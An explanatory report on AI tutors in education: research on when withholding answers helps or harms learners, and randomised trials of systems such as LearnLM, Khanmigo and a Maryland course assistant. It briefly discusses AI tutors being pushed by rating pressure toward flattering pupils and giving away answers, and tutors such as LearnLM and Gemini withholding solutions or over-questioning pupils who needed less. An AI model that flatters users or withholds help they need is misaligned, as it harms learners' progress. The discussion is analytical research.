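The gap between ratings and learning can be large. At Harvard, students learned about half a standard deviation more from classes they rated about half a standard deviation lower. But the gap's size and direction vary, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant from the ratings. Nor can a developer assume that unpopular help is good, because some low ratings are deserved, such as those for a tutor that asks confusing questions.

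The gap between ratings and learning may also grow when a company trains on ratings. The calculus teachers and Harvard instructors had not gone through thousands of rounds of adjustment to please their students. Training a tutor to maximise ratings could therefore harm learning more than the weak or negative link among ordinary teachers suggests.

Ratings are more useful for things that learners can judge directly. A pupil knows whether a reply took too long, whether the tone annoyed her and whether she gave up because she didn't understand the question. These matter even to a developer who cares only about learning, because pupils can't learn from a tutor they have stopped using. The developer could investigate sharp falls in ratings and reject versions that pupils dislike too much to use, then choose among the rest by what pupils can do later without help. *Online LLM Personalization from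 Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) similarly recommends combining students' preferences with measures of learning, though its students were simulated.

Asking experts instead of learners avoids some of these errors, and the experts who read LearnLM's conversations favoured it more than the people who had played the learners did. But experts' opinions can also differ from test results. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) had expert tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems written by different AI tutors, and separately tested people after an hour of tutoring. Some of the AI tutors that scored poorly on teaching quality still produced learning gains comparable to those from human tutors.

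## When does holding back an answer help, and when does it harm?

Expert raters and judge models can steer a tutor well only if they apply the right principles. LearnLM's rubric penalizes a tutor for giving answers away too quickly, and EDUARDO loses its reward for handing over a solution. But if some learners need to see the answer, a model trained to withhold it will teach them badly. One expert who tried LearnLM thought it held back too much with a student who clearly needed to be told the answer.

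In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this problem the "assistance dilemma". They worked on Cognitive Tutors, programs that check each step of a pupil's work and offer hints. Too little help may leave a pupil stuck or guessing, and too much leaves nothing to work out. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes their view that the dilemma is "a central battleground of the education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. Koedinger and Aleven argued that the best level of help depends on the aim of the lesson and on what the student already knows, and they did not expect either side to be right.

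### What learners gain from working it out

Learners often remember more when they have to produce something themselves, as in the experiment where people recalled short passages instead of rereading them. Psychologists call this retrieval practice. A tutor that supplies a rule every time the pupil needs it gives her no chance to practice recalling it.

Learners can also explain the reason for a step in their own words, as reply (d) asks the pupil to do. This is called self-explanation. Aleven and Koedinger found that pupils who had to give a reason for each step in a geometry tutor understood the material better than pupils who only solved the problems.

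Manu Kapur, one of EDUARDO's developers, is best known for his experiments on "productive failure", in which students first attempt a problem that nobody has taught them to solve, such as inventing a measure of how much a set of scores varies. Most don't find the standard formula. The teacher then explains it and compares it with what they tried. In his experiments, these students generally used the formula as well as students who had been taught it first, and understood the idea behind it better. The attempt seems to prepare them for the explanation, perhaps because they have found out what a good formula has to do.

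In productive failure, students struggle with a problem first, but they still get an explanation afterward. A tutor that never gave the explanation would leave its students with only a failed attempt. Retrieval practice also requires that students have already seen the material. The people in those experiments had read the passage before they tried to recall it, whereas a pupil who has never seen anyone solve a two-step equation has no method to recall.

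### What beginners gain from being shown

A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step. John Sweller and other researchers attribute its value to the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about and can handle only a few new things at once. A beginner who has to search for a method uses most of that capacity on the search and has little left to notice why a step worked. An example removes the need to search. A meta-analysis of 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations.

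When people who already know a method are given an explanation of it, they have to match the explanation to what they would have done anyway, which takes effort they could have spent on practice. Help that is good for beginners can therefore be bad for more advanced learners, which is known as the "expertise reversal effect". *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews several dozen comparisons relevant to this effect.

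In one study, Kalyuga and Sweller gave high-school students a pre-test in coordinate geometry and used the scores to split them into a less knowledgeable and a more knowledgeable half of 21 each. Some students then studied worked examples while others solved problems. In the less knowledgeable half, students who had studied examples scored 1.20 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who had solved problems. In the more knowledgeable half, they scored 0.36 standard deviations lower. The effect sizes are imprecise because there were so few students, but the difference in effect between the halves was statistically significant.

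The table shows this result and four others from the review. The numbers are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the learners did better with more help.

| More help compared with less | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or solving problems, in coordinate geometry | +1.20 | −0.36 |
| Worked examples or exploring, in equations for electrical circuits | +0.69 | −0.33 |
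| Slow or fast withdrawal of worked steps, in circuit analysis | +1.30 | −0.47 |
| Direct help or none, with a scientific text and pictures | +1.32 | −0.15 |
| Questions as hints or no help, with the same material | +0.95 | −0.55 |

Students who know more at the start of an experiment may also be quicker or keener, which could explain part of the pattern. The experiment in the second row avoids this problem because it followed the same 17 trainees throughout. They learned more from worked examples when they were new to the subject, and more from exploring after several training sessions. In another experiment of this kind, the advantage of worked examples over problem solving shrank from 0.90 to 0.23 but did not reverse. Kalyuga describes this as the advantage disappearing.

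The last two rows, from a study by Seufert, are the closest to the choice between (a) and (d). The less knowledgeable students benefited from questions that served as hints, but rather more from specific, direct help. For the more knowledgeable students, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A third group, who lacked the basic concepts of the subject, could not use either kind of help.

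Later work supports the general pattern. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.51 standard deviations better with strong support than with weak support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did about 0.43 worse. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies covered primary schools. Brunstein, Betts and Anderson found in 2009 that algebra students with plenty of practice did better with little guidance, while those with less practice needed more.

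The benefit of self-explanation also seems to depend on prior knowledge. In *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, students with little prior knowledge gained the most understanding from studying worked examples, while those with more prior knowledge gained the most from formulating their own arguments.

Showing someone everything at once still isn't good teaching. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton in which adults taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to make the next move. Three tutors mostly demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, and Wood and Middleton called the result "disastrous".

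Reply (a) is itself a worked example, so by this evidence it could be a good reply to a beginner. In a lesson built on worked examples, the pupil studies the solution and then solves a similar problem. When reply (a) fails to teach, it is usually because the pupil copies x = 5 into her exercise book and closes the chat without solving another problem.

### Asking before telling

Asher and colleagues ran their experiment with 400 American adults, all beginners. They recruited participants online and kept only those who could not write an equation for a rectangular field with a river along one side and 200 feet of fence around the rest. The participants then practised on three other fence problems, one with a gate, one with internal dividers and one with materials at different prices. Everyone had to attempt each problem before getting feedback, and only the feedback differed between groups.

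A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the explanations and also acted as the Socratic tutor, told to withhold the answer and ask guiding questions. The test followed immediately, and its main part was harder versions of the three practice problems.

| Feedback after each attempt | Test score on practised skills | Minutes of practice | "The feedback was helpful" (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 | 4.18 |
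| Answer and a general explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 4.43 |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own mistake | 42% | 7.3 | 4.77 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 13.3 | 5.03 |

The Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the average of the two groups that read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they weren't looking for this result, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = .048). The advantage did not extend to other skills. On a problem about a fence with a missing side, like the screening question, all four groups improved about equally. On a problem that combined several features, the group that had seen only the correct answers had the highest average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

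Explaining the answer did not reliably teach people more than showing it. The difference was not significant (p = .094), and even that result overstates the benefit of written explanations, because it counts the Socratic group among those who received one. The two groups that only read explanations averaged 45 per cent, against 41 per cent for the group shown only the answer. Participants nevertheless rated feedback with an explanation as more helpful. Those who read about their own mistakes gave the second-highest rating but scored only one point more than people who saw no explanation.

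The Socratic tutor gave beginners a great deal of help, so these results conflict less than they seem to with the case for showing beginners what to do. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed the amount of fence, and then whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it. The participant then corrected the equation. Most studies of expertise reversal vary how much help learners get, whereas this tutor withheld only the final equation and broke the rest into steps a beginner could manage.

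The tutor also stated and explained the equation if a participant had not found it after six replies. Participants reached the correct equation with the tutor's help after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64 per cent. A tutor that never gave the equation would have left participants stuck in many of the other cases. Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their mistakes did better on the test, but more capable people would probably have done both.

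The questions took an extra six minutes. The other groups needed about seven minutes for three problems, so they could have done two or three more in that time. Asher and colleagues expect that people with large gaps in their knowledge would still do better with the tutor, but they did not test this. Worked examples tend to save time. According to *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, eight studies found that adding examples to Cognitive Tutors helped mainly by reducing the time students needed for instruction.

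### Pupils who click through the hints

Letting pupils decide how much help to take may resolve the dilemma. Cognitive Tutors usually offered a series of hints for each step. The early hints pointed to the relevant idea, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, gave the exact entry. For 3x + 7 = 22, the series might begin with "What has been added to 3x?" and end with "Type 3x = 15".

Aleven and Koedinger found that many pupils using a tutoring program's hints clicked straight to the last one, too fast to have read the others. Some pupils who kept making mistakes didn't ask for help. Ryan Baker and colleagues studied a wider habit they called "gaming the system", which includes racing through hints and entering guesses until the program accepts one. Pupils who did this often learned less than pupils who had started with similar knowledge. Gaming was also more closely linked to poor learning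 than other kinds of off-task behaviour, such as chatting with classmates. The link doesn't prove that gaming caused the poor results, since pupils may game most when they are already lost.

Developers responded by delaying the answer. By 2005, Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools made pupils wait before seeing the last hint, apparently without any experiment showing that waiting helped them learn.

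Shih, Koedinger and Scheines found that pupils who paused to think after reading the last hint, which gives the answer, tended to learn more, and suggested that these pupils were treating it as a worked example. A pupil who asks for the answer may therefore be taking a shortcut or learning in a sensible way. The request alone doesn't show which, but what the pupil does next gives a better indication.

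The same difficulty arises with a chat tutor. The fence tutor gave out the equation once it had replied six times, so a pupil could have got it by repeatedly typing "I don't know". If a developer removed that limit, a pupil avoiding work would have to think or leave, but so would one who had tried and run out of ideas.

### The same mistake from two pupils

Suppose two pupils have both written 3x = 29, and one of them first saw equations yesterday. When the tutor asks how she got from 22 to 29, as in (d), she says that the 7 moves to the other side, a rule she half remembers. The hint in (c), that she needs to undo the "+ 7", may not help her either, because nobody has shown her what undoing means in an equation.

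The tutor could solve a different equation for her, such as 2x + 5 = 17. It would subtract 5 from both sides, because 5 had been added, to get 2x = 12, and then divide both sides by 2 to get x = 6. It could then ask her why the 5 disappeared from the left side, and send her back to her own equation. Reply (a) might work nearly as well if she then had to solve 5x + 4 = 39 by herself.

The other pupil has solved fifty of these equations and made a slip in this one. She only needs to hear that her second line doesn't follow from the first. A full solution would take her through steps she already knows, and a string of small questions like the fence tutor's would be almost as tedious. Once she has corrected the line, she would probably learn more from an equation with x on both sides, such as 5x + 7 = 2x + 22.

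Whether to hold back an answer also depends on what the lesson is meant to teach. If 3x + 7 = 22 is the last line of a physics problem about forces, stopping to discuss the algebra would distract from the physics, so the tutor might as well supply x = 5. Praising 3x = 29 is wrong in all of these cases, so developers can train against (b) with much more confidence than against (a).

### What a training target would need

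The rule "don't give the answer" is easy for a judge to check, but it is wrong for some learners. A lesson that opened with a worked example would probably fail EDUARDO's gate, even if the pupil had never seen the method. LearnLM's principle of adapting to the learner is sounder, but to apply it a rater must work out what the learner knew, and a transcript may contain little evidence of that.

Average results would not reveal the problem. If a developer tried out a strongly supportive tutor on equal numbers of the two kinds of learner in the meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, the benefit of 0.505 and the loss of 0.428 would nearly cancel:

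average effect = (0.505 − 0.428) / 2 ≈ 0.04

The developer might conclude that the amount of support hardly matters, although it mattered a good deal to almost everyone in the trial. A reward based on each learner's own progress would separate the two effects, but the tutor could adjust its support accordingly only if it could tell the learners apart.

To decide whether to hold back an answer, a tutor needs to estimate what the learner knows. Cognitive Tutors estimate this from a pupil's performance and use it to choose problems, whereas a chat assistant may have only a few lines of text. The assistant can still learn something from how the pupil works. Kalyuga notes that people who know a type of problem well typically skip intermediate steps, so a pupil who goes from 3x + 7 = 22 straight to x = 5 probably needs less explanation than one who writes out every line. The assistant can also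 ask the pupil for the next step before deciding how much to say.

One advantage of the LearnLM team's approach is that a teacher's instructions can help the tutor estimate what a pupil knows. The teacher knows what the class has covered, but not which pupil will be using the tutor. An instruction such as "after two failed attempts, show a worked example of a similar problem" would let the tutor respond to the individual, which a ban on revealing solutions would prevent.

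The estimate also has to change as the pupil learns. In the study in the third row of the expertise reversal table, Reisslein gave engineering students complete worked examples, then removed steps for them to fill in until they were working alone. The slow schedule removed one more step with every second example, and the fast schedule removed one more with every example. Beginners did much better with the slow schedule, while students who already knew more did better with the fast one.

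A tutor rewarded after a single problem can't learn to withdraw its help in this way, which may be why EDUARDO stopped asking its student to work independently. If a training episode instead covered five or six problems and ended with a test the learner took alone, ideally some days later, a tutor that explained the first problem fully and said almost nothing about the fifth could get a higher reward than one that gave the same help throughout.

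If the learner in that longer episode is another language model, it would have to respond to help as people do, with full explanations helping it at first but hurting it later. If hearing what it already knew never made the simulated student worse off, the tutor would have no reason to say less as the student improved.

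## What trials with students have found

Most of the evidence on LearnLM and EDUARDO comes from experts reading transcripts and from a language model taking tests. Researchers have also given AI tutors to thousands of students, usually choosing at random who got one, then compared what each group could do.

Researchers changed different things in these trials. Some compared the same model under two sets of instructions, while others added a tutor to a practice platform or rebuilt whole lessons around a chatbot. Each trial is evidence about the effect of whatever the researchers changed, so a successful lesson that used a model trained to teach may be weak evidence that the training helped.

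Many of the effects are small. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of her year group to a position above about 54 per cent of it.

### Telling an ordinary model to hold back

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey four 90-minute maths sessions over a semester. Pupils practised, then took an exam without help. One group practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Another used a guarded tutor, the same model with guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI.

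| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

The ordinary chatbot raised performance but reduced learning, as expected from the older experiments on guidance. The guarded tutor did not reduce learning, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone, even though their practice scores had more than doubled.

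*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest in the guarded tutor once they realised it would not give them answers. But the pupils who used it had the highest practice scores of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest. Another possibility is that the hints left them too little to work out for themselves.

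Both versions ran on GPT-4, so the trial shows what instructions and teachers' guidance can do without further training. They prevented the harm but did not produce a benefit.

Later experiments have made it less clear that withholding answers was what protected the pupils. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026, November edition), a Stanford University review of 52 causal studies, compares the Turkish trial with two newer ones. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, with some getting the answer and an explanation at once and others getting encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer at once scored higher on the test afterwards, though the others found their feedback more encouraging. Fütterer and colleagues added prompts about motivation or learning strategies to a GPT-4o chatbot for 241 German pupils,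 who learned no more than pupils with the standard version.

Walker and colleagues point out that teachers wrote guidance for the Turkish tutor, whereas Cao and colleagues' chatbot produced its own hints and the German prompts added nothing about the subject. The quality of the hints may therefore matter more than withholding the answer. Nobody has tested this directly, and the three experiments also differed in subject and student age.

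Two other trials, which used chatbots instructed to teach, had better results but less informative comparisons. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues gave physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-designed active-learning class. On tests given immediately afterward, the students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson. According to KQED, the researchers had told the tutor to give only one step at a time and to encourage students to try first. In a trial with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan, students who used ChatGPT's study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who had feedback from classmates or no activity. Neither trial included a group that used the same chatbot without teaching instructions, so the benefit could have come from having any capable assistant or from the way the researchers had planned the lesson.

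### Tutors trained to teach

Google and its partners have run two trials of models with LearnLM's training. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the first, which lasted seven weeks and involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online maths platform, for an hour a week.

The platform Eedi offered help whenever a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to see a prewritten hint about the misconception behind their answer and the other 74 to enter a text chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or LearnLM would draft them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace.

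| Share of pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative, because the pupil faced a new topic without help, but it is also the least certain. The 95 per cent intervals for LearnLM (61.1 to 71.2) and human tutors (55.8 to 65.4) overlap, and the interval for the 5.5 percentage point difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimate a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM's sessions were better than the human tutors'. They are much surer that LearnLM's sessions were better than written hints.

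A single multiple-choice question on the next topic doesn't test whether learning lasts. Because pupils in the tutoring group switched between the two kinds of chat, the trial could not measure the effect of either kind over a term. The switching may also have hidden part of LearnLM's advantage, because several tutors said they learned new ways of questioning pupils from its drafts, and they could have used these when working alone.

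The human checks matter more for interpreting the result. Tutors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. But 44 per cent of the tutors' edits, the largest share, were made to change the pace before pupils became exasperated. LearnLM tended to keep asking pupils why an answer was right after they had found it, and one tutor described the typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

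The 66.2 per cent figure therefore reflects LearnLM working with an experienced teacher who could cut its questions short. Without that teacher, more pupils might have given up. Some of the experts who played pupils in Google's arena also found Gemini too strict.

Eedi's *Launched* calls these findings "signposts, not conclusions" and announces a larger, 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils at ten schools. Each pupil keeps the same kind of help throughout and takes a standardised maths test. One group gets prerecorded videos and practice questions, another gets a human tutor, and two get an AI tutor whose messages a human checks. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also receives information about the pupil's past work. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to have appeared by the start of December.

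The results may still leave many questions unanswered when they appear. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's registration, lists a planned sample of 1,200 pupils and gives priority to comparing the two AI groups. It estimates only a 58.6 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a further trial that should cover about 5,900 pupils in the 2026–27 school year.

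Google's second trial, in Sierra Leone, produced a larger effect. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that 1,763 junior secondary pupils at 12 schools took part over eight weeks, though Walker and colleagues put the sample at 1,423. Teachers in one group used Guided Learning, the Gemini mode that draws on LearnLM's training, in about half of their maths lessons. The teachers set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work. The comparison group had standard lessons.

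Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more with Guided Learning. Google's announcement equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that these pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a country where pupils usually learn faster. The announcement gives no margin of error.

The trial tested a package that included Gemini, lesson plans, teacher training, work in pairs and a new activity. Ghahramani credits much of the success to the teachers. Pupils whose teachers met a target of 12 hours' use gained more than average, but those teachers may have been better organised or faced fewer power cuts and absences.

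Pupils who were already stronger in maths benefited most. Guiding questions appeared in 76 per cent of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2 per cent. Research on worked examples suggests that beginners often need to see more solutions than this, so giving so few may have held some of them back. Weaker pupils may also have had more trouble reading the messages or putting their questions into words.

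Over the eight weeks, the share of pupils' questions that asked for a solution fell from 25 per cent in the first week to 10 per cent in the last. Ghahramani takes this as a sign that pupils wanted to understand the work, but they may equally have learned that Gemini didn't give them solutions when asked. Either way, pupils kept using a tutor that withheld solutions, though in lessons where a teacher expected them to use it.

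### Adding a tutor to maths practice

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Pupils who were behind in maths already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In grades that the researchers picked at random, pupils spent this session practising on Khan Academy, where they could open the AI tutor Khanmigo with a click or ignore it. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. The other grades carried on with their usual work, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software.

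The programme raised scores on a standard maths test by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme improved. Good human tutoring raises results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but it can cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year, compared with about $15 for this programme.

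On its blog, Khan Academy emphasises a different figure from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect on a pupil who stayed in the programme for the whole of the second year. It adds that many pupils in the comparison group also used software, so Khan Academy may have outperformed the alternatives. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how much of the effect came from Khanmigo rather than the exercises around it.

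Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo contributed much. An hour of practice in their trial raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. Pupils in the programme who mastered more skills made more progress, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with more progress once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered.

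Records from 563 pupils in the second year show that pupils rarely asked for help. Although 96 per cent sent Khanmigo at least one message, the typical pupil contacted it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake.

The messages were also thin:

- 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions.
- 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts.
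- 15 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
- 13 per cent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer.
- 9 per cent had nothing to do with maths, such as requests for a joke.

Oreopoulos and Low note that a bare answer may show little effort, but that a tutor that keeps asking questions also invites such answers. If Khanmigo asks what 22 minus 7 is, "15" is a good reply. A researcher reading it can tell that the pupil responded, but not whether she understood why she was subtracting.

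A shorter trial in the same district measured more directly what an AI tutor adds to practice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues had more than 6,000 pupils spend one maths lesson on a platform called NUMI, with videos, exercises and worked solutions. They randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. They also required some pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on. About a week later, all the pupils took a short test.

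The AI tutor slowed pupils down, and they completed about one fewer question in the first exercise. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Among pupils who needed three correct answers in a row, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on a question like those in the first exercise. This gain was about as large as the gain from practising the topic at all, but it was only marginally significant. The tutor made essentially no difference on a topic they had not practised.

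The rule requiring three correct answers gave pupils a reason to use the tutor well, because a pupil who copied one answer would still face the next question alone. The pupil with 3x + 7 = 22, for example, might have to solve 5x + 4 = 39 and two more equations before she could finish. Neither the rule nor the tutor clearly improved test results by itself, so the small benefit of combining them should be tested in another trial before a school relies on it.

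### A university assistant and lower grades

In one large trial, access to an AI tutor may have left students worse off. The University of Maryland tested the tutor in autumn 2025 before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which included 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add the tutor to their courses, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

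The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor. The trial therefore tested giving students a course assistant that could teach, rather than a model trained to teach.

Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all the courses, the estimate was 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The abstract of the October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure for grades.

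The trial included 2,379 students, but its results are less precise than if Liu and colleagues had randomised each student. They randomised instructors instead, into two groups of 15, so a few strict markers or weak classes in one group could shift the average. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of these differences, but leaves fewer instructors to compare. Final grades can also depend on how each instructor marks and on whether students hand work in, unlike scores on the common tests used in Tennessee and Sierra Leone.

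Students with access also took part less in their online courses. Their recorded participation, which covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the number of days they were active fell by 0.51. Some decline was natural, because students could ask the assistant about a deadline instead of looking it up, but that would not explain a drop in activities such as quizzes.

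The likelier explanation seems to be that the assistant displaced other useful parts of the course. If students had instead had it do their work, as many of the Turkish pupils may have done, their homework scores should have risen while their exam results fell, but the effects on homework were zero or negative. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, though this could reflect the kind of student who chose to use it.

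Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8 per cent of requests. Practice or test preparation accounted for 11.3 per cent, and feedback on the student's own work for only 0.7 per cent. The first category includes both requests to explain a concept and requests for the answer, so the figures don't show how many students were avoiding effort.

The estimated loss was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their families to attend university. Liu and colleagues found little evidence that the loss differed between most other groups, so this difference may partly reflect chance. If it is real, the assistant did the most harm to students who had fewer people at home to ask about university work.

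### The comparison that is still missing

Of the 52 studies in the Stanford review, 42 concern tools for students. AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they have it do their work, but Walker and colleagues found that neither use gives consistent results. Products designed for education do not always do better than general chatbots. The March edition from Stanford SCALE, which covered only 20 studies, had already found that gains made with AI can shrink or vanish once students work without it.

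As in the studies of lectures, students' opinions are not a reliable guide to how much they learn. In a trial in England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, although pupils preferred it and thought it more helpful. Walker and colleagues report the same pattern across several studies, in which AI improved students' experience but not their results.

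Few studies test students more than a week later, so the review doesn't show whether the gains last. Many of the newest studies are small experiments with university students. The results also come from older models, because companies replace their models faster than researchers can finish a trial. A newer model may explain better and make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make students more likely to ask it questions.

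To find out whether training on good teaching works, researchers would have to compare a trained model with the same model before that training. The main trials made other comparisons:

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Was any model trained to teach? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Instructions and teachers' guidance, or no AI | No |
| Eedi, 2025 | LearnLM with a human tutor, a human tutor alone, or written hints | Yes, LearnLM |
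| Sierra Leone | Lessons built around Gemini, or ordinary lessons | Yes, Gemini with LearnLM's training |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | The whole remedial programme | None reported |
| Tennessee, NUMI | An AI tutor on the same platform, and a rule for moving on | None reported |
| Maryland | A course with or without an assistant | None reported |

None of these trials, or the others in the Stanford review, compares a teaching-trained model with its own base model under the same instructions, so none isolates the effect of the fine-tuning. In the Eedi trial, LearnLM's base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, might have done nearly as well as LearnLM with the same prompt. It was already good at maths, and the prompt included instructions to ask Socratic questions and not reveal the answer, along with the misconception behind each pupil's mistake.

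The missing trial would be simple to design. Pupils would use the same platform with the same instructions, half with the trained model and half with its base, and take a test without help some weeks later. The EDUARDO researchers could run it because they have both versions of their tutor. Outsiders would find it harder with Gemini, because Google now mixes the teaching data into the model's general training, and the LearnLM Team and Eedi tell anyone who wants to repeat their trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

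The trial would also need to be large, because the difference in what pupils learn could easily be below 0.1 standard deviations, which Eedi's current trial would have a fair chance of missing. Experts only moderately preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro when both were instructed to teach, and in *TutorMoments* a good prompt closed much of the gap between EDUARDO and its base model. A second pair of groups, whose AI tutors have no teaching instructions, would be just as useful, since the training might matter most for pupils who have nobody to write a prompt for them.

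### When pupils don't open the tutor

Even a well-trained AI tutor helps only the pupils who use it. Barshay describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Results from those pupils can make a product look effective even when most of the class got nothing from it.

Pupils have often used AI tutors less than intended. In a study of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts, pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in the other, according to LA School Report. Giving pupils a human tutor to encourage them raised their use of the program but not their reading results. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson, one of the researchers, said that such tutors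 might still be effective, because pupils had used this one too little to test whether it worked.

Low use also makes it rational for a developer who cares only about learning to care whether pupils like the tutor. If the tutor has no effect on pupils who ignore it, then

average effect on the class = share of pupils who use it × average effect on those pupils

The tutors below are invented, with effects in standard deviations.

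| Tutor | Pupils who use it | Effect on those pupils | Average effect on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 10% | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Less demanding | 60% | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Gives answers freely | 90% | −0.05 | −0.045 |

The less demanding tutor helps the class as a whole more than the demanding one, although it teaches each user less. A developer might therefore be right to make a tutor friendlier, shorten its questions or let it explain sooner. But a company that tracked only the second column would keep making such changes until it had the third tutor, which does harm. A model that started out as a good teacher would then be under the same pressure that made ordinary assistants flatter people and hand over answers.

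Khan Academy is already trying to get pupils to use Khanmigo more. In January 2026, it made the chat window open by itself soon after an exercise loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. Khan Academy later began a broader redesign that brings Khanmigo into pupils' practice automatically, because pupils were not seeking its help on their own. A tutor can start conversations without flattering pupils, but it will reach more pupils who would rather be left alone. In the Tennessee trial, according to Chalkbeat, many pupils who did write to Khanmigo tried to talk it into giving them the answers, which would be an easy way to please them.

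Better design may raise use without that drawback. Barshay reports on a maths tutor called Goblins, which 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use during the 2025–26 school year. Pupils could speak to a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish and several other languages, and half of them solved at least two problems a week with it. Those who used it that much scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study was not randomised, so keener pupils may have used Goblins more and would have scored higher anyway. Only 6 per cent of pupils used it for half an hour a week.

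Teachers can also get pupils to use a tutor. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of pupils met or exceeded the target for use because their teachers had built the tutor into lessons. Eedi says that one trial of its platform succeeded and another found a smaller, non-significant effect. It says the effect was smaller because only a third of the teachers in that trial used the platform in class. When a teacher sets aside a lesson for a tutor, its developer doesn't have to make it please pupils to hold their attention, and can judge it by what they learn.

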